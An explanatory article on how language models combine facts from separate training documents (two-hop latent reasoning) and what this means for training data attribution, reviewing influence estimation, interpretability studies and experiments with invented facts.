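# How language models combine facts from several documents, and what this means for tracing knowledge to training data

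## Facts, documents and what it means for training data to cause an answer

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it on an enormous corpus of web pages, books, articles and code, and it can then answer many questions about the world without looking anything up. Training data attribution is the attempt to estimate how much particular parts of that corpus contributed to a given output. Engineers want to use it to find the source of an error, and publishers may want to use it to claim payment when a model draws on their work. Most methods examine the documents in the corpus one at a time, which is reasonable when one of them contains the answer.

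Sometimes a model answers a question correctly even though no training document states the answer. Suppose that document A, a profile on a personal website, contains "Nadia's favourite programming language is Scala", and document B, an encyclopedia article, contains "The creator of Scala is Martin Odersky". No training document connects Nadia with Odersky. A user asks the trained model who created Nadia's favourite programming language, and the model correctly answers "Martin Odersky". This example is slightly simplified from an experiment with invented people in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024).

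### From text to weights

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The usual training task is next-token prediction: the model reads a stretch of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A quantity called the loss measures how badly those predictions turned out. For a document d with tokens x₁ to x_T, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, write it as

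L(d) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is large when the model gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually followed. After each batch of text, an algorithm works out how a small change in every weight would alter the loss, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

When training reaches document A, the update makes "Scala" a little more probable after the words "Nadia's favourite programming language is". At another point, perhaps weeks later, document B makes "Martin Odersky" more probable after "The creator of Scala is". If B had read "Martin Odersky created Scala", the update would have made "Scala" more probable after Odersky's name instead. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on a statement in one direction fails to teach the reverse. Neither update stores a copy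 of the document or a record of its source. Both change the same weights that every other document changes, so nobody can read a fact's source directly from the finished model.

A fact's presence in the corpus also doesn't guarantee that the model can recall it at the end of training. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked pretraining in intervals of 20,000 steps. Models forgot some facts whose subject and answer had appeared together more than a thousand times, and learned others where the two had appeared together ten times or fewer.

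A model may also be able to recite a fact but not use it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained models on invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. A lenient grade accepted any reply that contained the relevant fact, while a strict grade accepted only a correct answer to the question. When the training data repeated a fact in two fixed formats, lenient scores were 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict ones. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap fell to 3 or 4 points. So a model could complete document A's sentence perfectly and still be unable to use the fact about Nadia's taste in languages to answer other questions.

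### One hop and two

A one-hop fact is a single relation between two things. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) writes such facts as triplets of source entity, relation and target entity, so A supplies (Nadia, favourite programming language, Scala) and B supplies (Scala, creator, Martin Odersky). A two-hop question needs two such facts, where the target of one is the source of the other. Here Scala is the bridge entity, which links the two facts and does not appear in the question.

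A model can write down the bridge before it answers. If it writes "Nadia's favourite programming language is Scala", the word "Scala" becomes part of the text from which it predicts the rest. The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. The model can also reply "Martin Odersky" immediately. Any joining of the two facts then has to happen inside the network's computation, which is called latent reasoning.

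Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model may first write that the year was 1989, or it may immediately answer "Camilo José Cela". Evans uses the term out-of-context reasoning only for the immediate answer, where the model draws a conclusion from premises that it learned in training and that do not appear in the prompt. He acknowledges that it is often unclear whether the model reasoned or had memorised the answer. Even if it did combine separate facts, an immediate answer does not show when it did so. In an earlier talk, *Out of Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans described two possible mechanisms, which can mix. The model may retrieve the facts one after another while it answers, or training may already have combined them, so that the model retrieves only the conclusion.

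This differs from the more familiar case in which a user or a search tool pastes documents A and B into the prompt, so the model can use both without having memorized either. In the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, the original model scored 4% on questions about the invented facts and 91%, leniently graded, when the prompt included the relevant fact. Training the same knowledge into the weights is less dependable. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) found that continued training on raw text only marginally improved performance on questions that require several facts.

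An investigator can test whether a document in the prompt affected an answer by deleting it and running the model again, which takes seconds. A document in the training corpus has already changed the weights, so deleting it properly means retraining the model from scratch without it.

### Support and influence

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that two groups of researchers use the word "attribution" for different relations. Corroborative attribution means finding sources that back up an output's claims. Contributive attribution means finding training sources that led the model to produce the output. In plainer words, the first relation is support and the second is influence. A document supports an answer if its text states or entails the answer. It influences an answer if training without the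 document, or with more of it, would change the model's output.

Support is a relation between texts and does not depend on the model. The same documents would support the same answer from another model, whether or not any model had been trained on them. Worledge and colleagues list three common tests for support: the source contains the exact words of the answer, contains a valid paraphrase of it, or logically entails it. These tests can give different results, as Nadia's question shows. Document B contains "Martin Odersky", so it passes the exact-match test, as would any page that mentions him. But B does not entail that Odersky created Nadia's favourite language, because it contains nothing about Nadia. Document A does not entail this either, but A and B together do, so a pair of documents can support an answer that neither supports alone.

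A chain of thought reduces this difficulty because each sentence in it can have its own source. Worledge and colleagues let separate clauses of an output point to separate sources, but an answer consisting only of the name "Martin Odersky" can't be divided this way.

Influence depends on the model and its history. Its definition compares two models, one trained on the whole corpus and one trained on the corpus minus some document z:

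influence of removing z = f(model trained without z) − f(model trained with z).

Here f is the measure of model behaviour being studied, which *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls the target function. As a made-up example, suppose the full model gives "Martin Odersky" a probability of 0.60 and a model trained without document A gives it 0.02. If f is the probability of the answer, the influence of removing A is −0.58. If f is the loss on the answer (the negative natural logarithm of that probability), the influence is 3.91 − 0.51 = +3.40. Both results mean that A made the answer more likely, but the difference in sign often causes confusion in the literature.

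Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that influence is undefined until someone specifies the behaviour, the change to the data and the training process that follows the change. They used a simple image classifier, small enough for them to compute the effects accurately. Removing a training example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of the examples. Measuring the classifier's raw score for a class instead of its loss also changed the rankings. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree about documents A and B without either being wrong. Training also involves randomness, so Li and colleagues define influence as an average.

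The effect of removing a document can also be measured in two ways, by the change in the model's loss on its original answer or by the change in the answer's meaning. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a source turns the reply into "At least 3,000 kilometers", the content has changed. If the reply becomes "3,475,000 meters", the content is the same, though the loss on the original wording may have changed a lot. Similarly, removing a document might raise the loss on "Martin Odersky" while the model still gives that answer.

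In practice, the texts that support a fact can differ from the texts that influence a model's answer. For each of 5,415 facts, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. They compared BM25, a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, with their own method, TrackStar, which estimates influence from the model's gradients. BM25 was better at finding support, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.592 against TrackStar's 0.365. This score equals 1 when the top result always states the fact.

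Then they gave an 8-billion-parameter model a single extra training step on each retrieved sentence. BM25's sentences raised the probability of the right answer by 0.41% on average, TrackStar's by 0.90%, and sentences that the dataset itself marks as stating the fact by 0.52%. The extra step at the end of training substitutes for removing each sentence and retraining, which would take too much compute at that scale, so the experiment tests the effect of adding data more directly than the effect of removing it. Even so, the clearest statement of a fact was often not the text that most increased the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's results came closer to the supporting sentences as models grew and trained for longer.

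### What "matching a document" can mean

Tracing an answer to single documents can mean searching for a document that states the answer, estimating each document's influence on it, or adding up those estimates to get the influence of a collection. These methods fail on Nadia's question for different reasons, though people treat them as the same.

Searching the training data for the answer fails because no page states it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds word-for-word matches between a model's reply and its full training data, roughly 4.6 trillion tokens, in about four and a half seconds. For the reply "Martin Odersky", a search of this kind returns pages that contain the name, perhaps including B, but not A, which shares no words with the reply. A longer reply that repeated the phrase "Nadia's favourite programming language" could match A as well, but an investigator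 who expected to find a page stating the answer might still conclude that the model had guessed. Liu and colleagues warn against reading a match as a cause of the output or as evidence for it.

Influence estimates can in principle pick out A, because they do not require a document to state the answer. In one example from Chang and colleagues, the question was about a man's native language, and the passage TrackStar ranked highest gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. That does not entail that he spoke Dutch, but it supplies one hop of the inference.

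Problems arise when documents can replace one another. Nadia's profile may be the only page about her, but many pages name the creator of Scala. If only B is removed, the model learns the same fact from the others. B's influence is then close to zero, as is the influence of every other such page, even though the model needs at least some of them to answer. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, lists this among the limits of influence functions, the gradient-based estimates that most researchers use instead of retraining.

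High influence scores also need careful interpretation. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) examined facts that a small model learned from Wikipedia but a second model did not learn after the researchers filtered out the relevant sentences. Among the ten sentences with the highest estimated influence on each fact, only 19% mentioned both of its entities, and 66% mentioned just one. This may partly reflect what models learn from, because single mentions are far more common. It is probably also partly an artefact, since 22% of the sentences were fragments without a finite verb, which the researchers attribute to how they scaled the scores.

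Adding up the scores introduces a further error, even when every score is exact. Deng and colleagues note that attribution to groups of examples often assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of a group equals the sum of its members' effects. In the made-up example, if B is the only page that names Scala's creator, removing either A or B lowers the probability of "Martin Odersky" from 0.60 to 0.02. The two scores sum to −1.16, a larger drop than any probability can undergo, while removing both documents lowers the probability by only 0.58. If the corpus starts with neither document, adding just one of them has no effect, so the scores sum to zero, though adding both raises the probability by 0.58. Documents like these are complementary. With redundant documents, such as a hundred pages that all name Scala's creator, the sum of the removal scores is too small, because each score is near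 zero even though removing all hundred pages would destroy the answer. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) aims to correct such sums by adding a term for every pair of examples in the group.

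## How a model joins two separately stored facts without writing out the steps

The language models in this research are transformers. A transformer represents each token of a question as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and revises the hidden states in a fixed series of layers. Several of the experiments below used Llama 3 8B, a 32-layer model that Meta released in 2024. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token's hidden state separately. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and produces one new token.

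A model that replies "Martin Odersky" without a chain of thought has to produce the first token of that name in a single forward pass. Within the pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers computed, so layer 10 can't use anything from layer 20. The model therefore has to reach "Scala" early enough for the remaining layers to retrieve its creator, and those layers have to hold that fact.

### Two lookups in one pass

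Suppose the prompt reads "The creator of Nadia's favourite programming language is". On the simplest account, early layers retrieve the fact from document A, so the hidden state at the word "language" comes to represent Scala. Attention carries this representation to the last token, "is", where later layers use it to look up the fact from document B. The final layer turns the result into a high probability for "Martin".

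*Hopping Too Late* looked for these stages in six models from 2023 and 2024, using prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where John Lennon is the bridge entity and Yoko Ono is the answer. To see what a hidden state represented, the researchers copied it into a different prompt, designed to produce a short description of an entity, and read what the model wrote. When Llama 3 8B answered correctly, this method first recovered the bridge at about layer 9 on average, from the hidden state at "Imagine", and the answer between layers 13 and 14, from the hidden state at the last token. The technique misses a good deal. It recovered the bridge in 46% of the correct cases and the answer in only 74%, though the model had answered correctly every time. The researchers also tested whether information passed between the two positions, for example by stopping the last token from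 attending to "Imagine" in blocks of seven layers. At least one of their three tests detected this in 78% of the correct cases.

Finding "John Lennon" in a hidden state doesn't prove that the model used it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) altered the bridge to test whether a model uses it. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, on the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They approximated its MLPs with 30 million "features", components that often respond to one recognisable concept, and traced which features activated which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

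The researchers then intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". The second lookup therefore used whichever state was represented in the middle of the network, even though the prompt still contained "Dallas".

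Lindsey's team also found that the model linked Dallas directly to Austin alongside the two-step route, a mixture of mechanisms that Evans had described as possible. A single answer may therefore depend on documents that place Dallas in Texas, others that name the capital of Texas, and others that mention Dallas and Austin together. The Dallas case can't show how common this is, because Lindsey's team obtained satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts they tried and chose their published examples from those.

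Longer chains fit the two-lookup account less well. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, decoded hidden states while models answered questions of two, three and four hops. On two-hop questions, the bridge was decodable in Llama 3 8B at about layer 5 and the answer at about layer 10, as expected. On four-hop questions, the final answer was decodable at layer 4.2 on average, before even the first bridge, at layer 5.6. A strict chain of lookups can't produce the answer before the bridges it depends on. The researchers suggest that early layers recall many associated entities at once, some more strongly than others, and that attention in later layers selects among them. The early recall resembles a guess from the wording of the question. Corrupting this recall reduced confidence in the right answer more in GPT-J, an older and weaker model, than in Llama 3 8B.

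A model can retrieve even a single newly learned fact by more than one route. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* transferred selected weights from a fine-tuned model to the original one, and found that models retrieve such facts either while processing the entity's name or at the last token, just before answering. One route was sometimes enough, but in other cases the model needed both. An early lookup followed by a late one is therefore best seen as the usual path for two-hop questions, not the only one.

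### Where the chain breaks

Models often fail to answer a two-hop question although they can answer both of its one-hop parts. The simplest explanation is that the model never retrieves the bridge. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested this on LLaMA 2, a family of models from 2023. One of their prompts was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. They took the hidden state x at the end of the song's title and applied the model's output step to it directly, which gives a recall score:

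recall(x) = log p(first token of "Stevie Wonder" | x).

If the model works out who the singer is, this score should be higher for "Superstition" than for a song by someone else, such as "Thriller". At the most favourable layer, it was higher in 71% of comparisons for the 7-billion-weight model and 78% for the 70-billion-weight model, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

To test the second hop, Yang and colleagues moved the hidden state in the direction that raises recall most steeply, replacing x with x + α∇recall(x) for a very small α. They then checked whether the model's predictions came closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in 64% of cases for the small model and 61% for the large one, so a tenfold increase in size had improved retrieval of the bridge but not its use. Results varied widely between kinds of question. When the prompt identified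 a country by its national anthem and asked for the president, stronger recall of the country helped in more than 80% of cases at every model size. The researchers changed one layer at a time, so they may have underestimated the effect.

A model may also retrieve the bridge too late. If the fact about John Lennon's wife is stored only in layers 8 to 12, the model can't use it when the bridge first appears at layer 15. In the prompts that Llama 3 8B got wrong despite knowing both facts, *Hopping Too Late* found that the bridge first appeared at about layer 12, three layers later than in the correct cases. The researchers then tried back-patching, which means running the prompt again with a hidden state from a later layer copied into an earlier one, so that the layers between can process it. For 32% to 66% of the failed prompts, depending on the model and the token, this produced the right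 answer with at least one pair of layers.

Those percentages show how many prompts could be repaired, because the researchers counted a prompt as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, so some successes may be luck. But in one LLaMA 2 model, back-patching at the last token worked best from upper layers to lower ones, which supports the explanation that the model had run out of layers.

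Storing the first fact in earlier layers than the second does not seem to be enough for a model to combine them. Balesni and colleagues tested this with Llama 3 8B, using invented people such as Russ, who is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They taught the model the marriages while updating only layers 0 to 12, and the birthplaces while updating only layers 12 to 24. Then they trained all layers on examples of two-hop questions, and repeated the whole cycle. This lowered the loss on new two-hop questions slightly, but it stayed close to the level of random answers. They also reasoned that random placement would put the facts in the right order about half the time, so a model whose only problem was order should already answer around half the questions. Their unmodified models performed at chance.

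Balesni's team suspect a different fault, a mismatch in how the model represents the bridge. "Russ is married to Hay" trains the model to produce "Hay". "Hay was born in Showing" trains it to look up a birthplace when it reads "Hay". Neither sentence trains the model to start a lookup from the internal state that produces "Hay". A chain of thought avoids the mismatch because the model writes "Hay" and then reads it like any other word.

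They also tried to supervise the bridge directly, by adding a second term to the training loss:

L = L(text) + c · L(bridge).

The added loss term applied to the output of layer 10 at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "Russ's spouse". One version rewarded hidden states from which the model's output step would predict "Hay". The other rewarded hidden states that resembled the vector the model uses when it processes "Hay". The added loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed high on new ones, and accuracy without a chain of thought did not improve. The model had apparently memorised which bridge went with which training question. The suspicion about form remains largely untested, because the model rarely had the right bridge on new questions and the added loss did not require later layers to use it.

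### Prolonged training

Researchers can test this more precisely with small models trained from scratch, because they know every fact the model has seen and every way the training data combined those facts. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 one-hop facts and trained an eight-layer transformer on them. The training data also included 273,600 two-hop facts, each joining two facts from the same 95% of the one-hop facts. The other 5% appeared only on their own.

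After about 14,000 training steps the model had learned its training data almost perfectly, but it answered at most 9.2% of unseen questions that joined facts from the 95%. The researchers kept training it for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on those questions approached 100%. Improvement that comes long after a model has fitted its training data is called grokking. Accuracy on questions that joined two facts from the 5% was still zero after 2 million steps.

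Wang and colleagues tracked the change inside the network. The bridge was present at layer 5 once the model had fitted its training data, but at first, altering it seldom changed the answer. Its effect on the answer grew as accuracy on new questions rose. So the model probably memorised each join first and only later built a second lookup in its upper layers.

The researchers explain the switch by the amount each method has to store. Memorising everything means storing 313,600 items (40,000 one-hop facts and 273,600 joins). The two-lookup method stores at most 80,000, because it needs one copy of the one-hop facts in the lower layers and another copy, in the upper layers, of those that serve as second hops. Training included a penalty on large weights, which slowly favours the method that stores less. Strengthening the penalty brought the switch forward, and so did adding more joins. With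 18 joins for every one-hop fact, the model answered 96.7% of the new questions before it had finished fitting its training data. Varied examples of facts in combination can therefore replace much of the prolonged training.

This also explains why accuracy stayed at zero on some questions. If a fact is never used as the second hop during training, there is no training pressure to store a copy of it in the model's upper layers.

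*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the set-up and examined the role of each fact separately. It also introduced a looped model, whose top four layers reuse the weights of its bottom four, so that a second lookup can draw on the same stored facts as the first. The table shows results on new questions, grouped by whether each fact had appeared in any join during training.

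| First fact appeared in joins | Second fact appeared in joins | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| No | Yes | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | Near chance | 97% |
| No | No | Near chance | 84% |

Whether the ordinary model succeeded depended only on how the second fact had appeared in training. When that model answers a one-hop question, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers just convert it into output. The upper layers therefore never learn to look up a fact that appears in training only by itself.

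Zhang's team also measured the mismatch of form that Balesni's team had proposed. They calculated the cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones) between the bridge's hidden state at layer 5 and the same entity's hidden state at layer 1 when its name appeared in the prompt. The similarity was −0.003 in the ordinary model and 0.81 in the looped one. On natural-language questions drawn from Wikidata, a database of facts, a looped model answered 66% of those in which neither fact had appeared in a join.

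These results may explain why the models tested by Balesni's team sometimes succeeded when the second fact was a real one from pretraining, such as who created Scala. A fact like that probably appears in many combinations in web text, which would put the question in the second row of the table. The team's questions that joined two invented facts belong in the bottom row, because those facts had never appeared in a join.

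He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, taught 2,000 new facts to models with shared weights that had already learned to answer two-hop questions. The models could immediately use a new fact as the first hop. When the new fact was the second hop, they retrieved the correct bridge but failed to complete the inference unless they received another long period of training or many more examples. Sharing weights therefore helps much less with facts a model learns later than with facts it learns alongside many joins.

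The same researchers trained one model that answered new two-hop questions correctly, even though the bridge entity never became decodable in its middle layers. The model later failed to combine new facts with old ones. A high score on new two-hop questions is therefore weak evidence that a model performs two lookups.

Ordinary pretraining differs greatly from these experiments, and nobody knows how often web text combines any given fact with others. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) measured how slowly models develop the ability to combine facts. Each prompt contained all the facts needed: it gave three people's birth years, stated that each of three other people was born in the same year as one of the first three, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Even with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing.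 The models are small by the standards of late 2026, but the result suggests that following a link from one fact to another is difficult in itself, regardless of where the facts are stored.

### Which documents write which lookup

In pretrained models too, a fact's role in the question determines which layers matter. In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model with 32 layers, on invented facts. They then asked questions that combined each invented fact with something the model already knew. After learning "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the model had to name the language spoken in John Doe's city. After learning "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", it had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The new fact is the first hop in the language question and the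 second hop in the mayor question.

The researchers ranked the correct answer among a set of options, with 0 as the best rank. They then repeated the fine-tuning while preventing some layers from changing. On questions like the one about language, freezing the first 24 layers worsened the average rank from 0.00 to 6.50, while freezing the last eight worsened it only to 0.10. On questions like the one about the mayor, freezing the last eight layers worsened the average rank from 1.80 to 6.60, while freezing the first 24 did no harm. In all these conditions, the model could still reproduce the new facts perfectly. Fine-tuning had stored each fact in both early and late layers, and the language questions depended mainly on the early copy, while the mayor questions depended on the late one.

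The success on the mayor questions seems to conflict with the results from the small models, which could not use a newly taught fact as a second hop. OLMo had already been trained on a very large amount of natural text, which may have taught its upper layers to look up facts in general. A good average rank is also easier to achieve than a correct answer. Feng and colleagues report that the effect often appeared only at certain learning rates (the size of each training update).

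Documents A and B, which have only Scala in common, may therefore act on different weights. A contributes to Nadia's answer mainly through early layers, and B mainly through late ones. B's influence can also change with the question, even when the fact is the same. If someone asks where the creator of Scala studied, B supplies the first hop, and the copy of its fact in the early layers matters most. So an influence score for B on the plain question "Who created Scala?" is an unreliable guide to its influence on the question about Nadia.

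*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) divides the facts a model can recite into "active" ones, which support new inferences, and "inert" ones, which do not. The best predictor of an active fact was whether a simple linear formula could extract it from the model's hidden states before fine-tuning. This predicted new inferences better than recall did, and it remained predictive when the researchers controlled for recall and for how often the subject appeared. The inferences they tested followed statistical regularities, so the finding may not carry over fully to two-hop questions.

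Other documents may matter because they taught the model to join facts. Feng's team invented a relation, "dax", between people and cities, and assigned an animal to each city. If John Doe "dax" Tokyo, and Tokyo's animal is the tiger, then John Doe "wug" the tiger. They trained models on "dax" facts and the "wug" conclusions that follow from them, in different orders, and then taught them "dax" facts about new people. All the models had learned every training statement, but those that had learned the facts before the conclusions, or both together, were much better at drawing the corresponding conclusions about the new people than those that had learned the conclusions first.

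The researchers next isolated the weight change from training on the conclusions after the facts, and added it to a model that had learned different facts about the same people. The average rank of the conclusions that followed from that model's facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding a weight change from training on the conclusions alone improved it only to 8.38. The first weight change therefore encoded a method for getting from a person to an animal, along with some memory of the original conclusions.

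If pretraining works in the same way, some of the documents that contributed to Nadia's answer mention neither Nadia nor Scala. A page about the inventor of someone else's favourite instrument could have helped teach the model to get from a favourite thing to its creator. The page's influence would depend on whether the model had already learned the underlying facts when it was trained on the page, so it could be large late in training and almost zero at the start.

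## Experiments with invented facts: taught together or apart

When a model correctly names the creator of someone's favourite programming language, it may have joined two facts, or it may have read the answer in its training data. A pretraining corpus is too large for researchers to search for every way a text could express the answer. Invented facts avoid this problem. In one example, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in the city of Showing. Researchers know which documents taught each fact, and they know that no document stated that Russ's spouse was born in Showing. A model that correctly answers where Russ's spouse was born therefore can't be remembering the joined answer.

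The drawback of invented facts is that researchers have to teach them artificially, either by briefly fine-tuning a model or by training a small model on little else. A model may fail to combine the facts because of how it was taught them, not because it is unable to combine them, so a failure is harder to interpret than a success.

### Facts in separate documents

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets like Russ, Hay and Showing. For 450 of them, the training data contained the two one-hop facts and the two-hop question, answered once with a chain of thought and once without, so that the model could learn how to join facts. For the other 243, the training data contained only the one-hop facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. They worded every question and answer in 30 ways, which gives (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 training examples.

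The paraphrases help prevent the problem O'Neill's team met, where a model can recite a fact but not use it. In a 2023 paper from the *Physics of Language Models* series, models learned invented biographies so well that they predicted the first token of each fact with more than 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they still answered almost none about the other half. Varying the wording of the biographies improved their accuracy on these questions. Without paraphrases, a model might fail two-hop questions only because it couldn't retrieve the separate facts.

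Balesni's team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the one-hop facts almost perfectly. They did well on the new two-hop questions when they could write a chain of thought, but performed at chance when they had to answer immediately.

Accuracy can miss a weak ability, so for Llama and Qwen the researchers also compared the loss on the right answers with the loss on answers shuffled among the test questions. A model with a slight preference for "Showing" after a question about Russ's spouse would have a lower loss on the right answers. The two losses stayed almost identical throughout training. Latent accuracy also remained at chance when the researchers left out the chain-of-thought examples or all the two-hop examples. It did not improve when they tried to control where the model stored the facts or to supervise the bridge.

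Models can also fail to combine facts that they learn in their main training, not just facts that fine-tuning adds afterwards. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birth city and an employer, and one friend and one enemy among the others. Each also had five biographies, which differed in wording and in the order of the facts. The main model had 124 million weights and went through this text about 650 times. After fine-tuning on one-hop questions, it answered at least 97% of them correctly but only 1% of two-hop questions, such as when a person's friend was born. Adding two-hop questions to the fine-tuning raised the two-hop score to 8% for the group of people those questions came from and left it at 1% for everyone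 else.

### Facts in the same document

Balesni's team then made one change, putting both facts about a triplet in the same training document, with Russ's marriage first and Hay's birthplace second. Llama 3 8B now answered two-hop questions about the test triplets correctly more often than chance, without a chain of thought. Adding sentences about the couple's heights and love of climbing between the two facts made little difference. Facts about three other couples lowered accuracy, and facts about ten others reduced it to chance, although the loss was still lower on the right answers than on random ones.

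This looks like evidence that a shared document teaches a model to reason from Russ to Hay to Showing. Balesni's team suggest a simpler explanation, which follows from next-token prediction. With separate documents, training raises

log p("Showing" | "Hay was born in"),

and with a shared document it raises

log p("Showing" | "Russ is married to Hay. Hay was born in").

In the shared document, the model predicts "Showing" from text that includes Russ's name, so the update can link the city directly to Russ. The model can then answer the two-hop question with a single lookup from Russ to Showing, without retrieving Hay. The same could happen when a developer packs separate documents into one training sequence, if the model can attend from one to the other.

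A direct link would also explain the effect of the other couples. A document about eleven couples mentions eleven cities after Russ's name, so Russ becomes a weaker clue to any one of them. Since training in one direction does not teach the reverse, the explanation also predicts that the effect should disappear if "Showing" comes before "Russ". Balesni's team never tried that order, so their results can't confirm this. Another useful test would be to ask the model where Russ himself was born, which the training data never states. A model that had only linked Russ with Showing would tend to answer "Showing".

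Karmim's team obtained much higher two-hop scores, but these too are probably mostly recall. They divided their invented people into two groups of 50,000, and each person's friends and enemies always came from that person's own group. Everyone had ordinary biographies, but one group, the exposed group, also appeared in text that combined facts about two people. The team fine-tuned the models on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested them on questions about the remaining quarter. The table shows two-hop accuracy on this test for the main model, built like GPT-2, and for a model of the same size built like Llama 3.

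| Extra text about the exposed group | Example | GPT-2 design | Llama design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Sentences without the bridge | "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Sentences with the bridge | "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford." | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Database-style records without the bridge | Marcus Halloway; friend's birth city; Ashford | 0.71 | 0.77 |
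| Database-style records with the bridge | Marcus Halloway; friend; Delia Crane; birth city; Ashford | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| All four kinds | | 0.76 | 0.78 |

For the unexposed group, two-hop accuracy never rose above 2%. Some of the extra text also made the models forget facts about these people, because it took up 70% of each training batch and left less room for biographies. With records that omitted the bridge, for example, the GPT-2 design answered only 40% of one-hop questions about the unexposed group. But forgetting can't explain the low two-hop accuracy in general, because with the same records the Llama design answered 99% of one-hop questions about this group and only 1% of two-hop questions.

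The model that scored 0.76 may have recalled answers instead of joining facts. The test questions were new, but the training text that helped had already stated their answers. A model that has read "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" needs only that sentence to say where his friend was born. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 0.01 even for exposed people, as one would expect if the model had stored two-hop answers individually. The model could also name a person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time, so it apparently answered some two-hop questions without being able to retrieve the bridge. This comparison is only suggestive, because Karmim and colleagues elsewhere report a one-hop accuracy of 99% for the same model. They too conclude that the models probably learned associations about particular people and not a general method of joining facts.

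It is harder to explain why accuracy stayed at chance with the sentences that included the bridge. They mention Marcus before Ashford, so they should have created a direct link between the two. One possibility is that the link wouldn't have improved the model's predictions. Delia Crane's own biographies also gave her birthplace, so once the model had learned it, it could predict "Ashford" from her name alone. In the experiment by Balesni's team, Hay's birthplace appeared only in documents that also mentioned Russ, so Russ's name was in the context whenever the model learned where Hay was born. Neither team tested this explanation. If it is right, co-occurrence creates a direct link mainly when the model hasn't already learned to predict the answer from the bridge.

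Direct links make an answer easier to trace. A document that contains both facts about Russ supports the answer by itself, and the model learned the answer from it, so a method that scores documents one at a time could find that document. Co-occurrence therefore affects whether a two-hop answer has one main source or several, as well as how often the model gets the answer right.

### One invented fact and one real one

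Balesni's team also tested questions in which only the first fact was invented. The example of Nadia, who likes Scala, comes from this experiment. The team wrote 17 sets of about 20 facts and fine-tuned a separate copy of Llama 3 8B on each set. Each set linked invented people to real things of one kind, such as programming languages. The team asked 63 kinds of question about the real things, including who created a language and when it first appeared. The models recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Without a chain of thought, they answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, although results varied widely between subjects.

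A model can't use a real fact it hasn't learned, so the realistic maximum was closer to 65% than to 100%. The models therefore combined roughly three in ten of the pairs of facts they could have combined.

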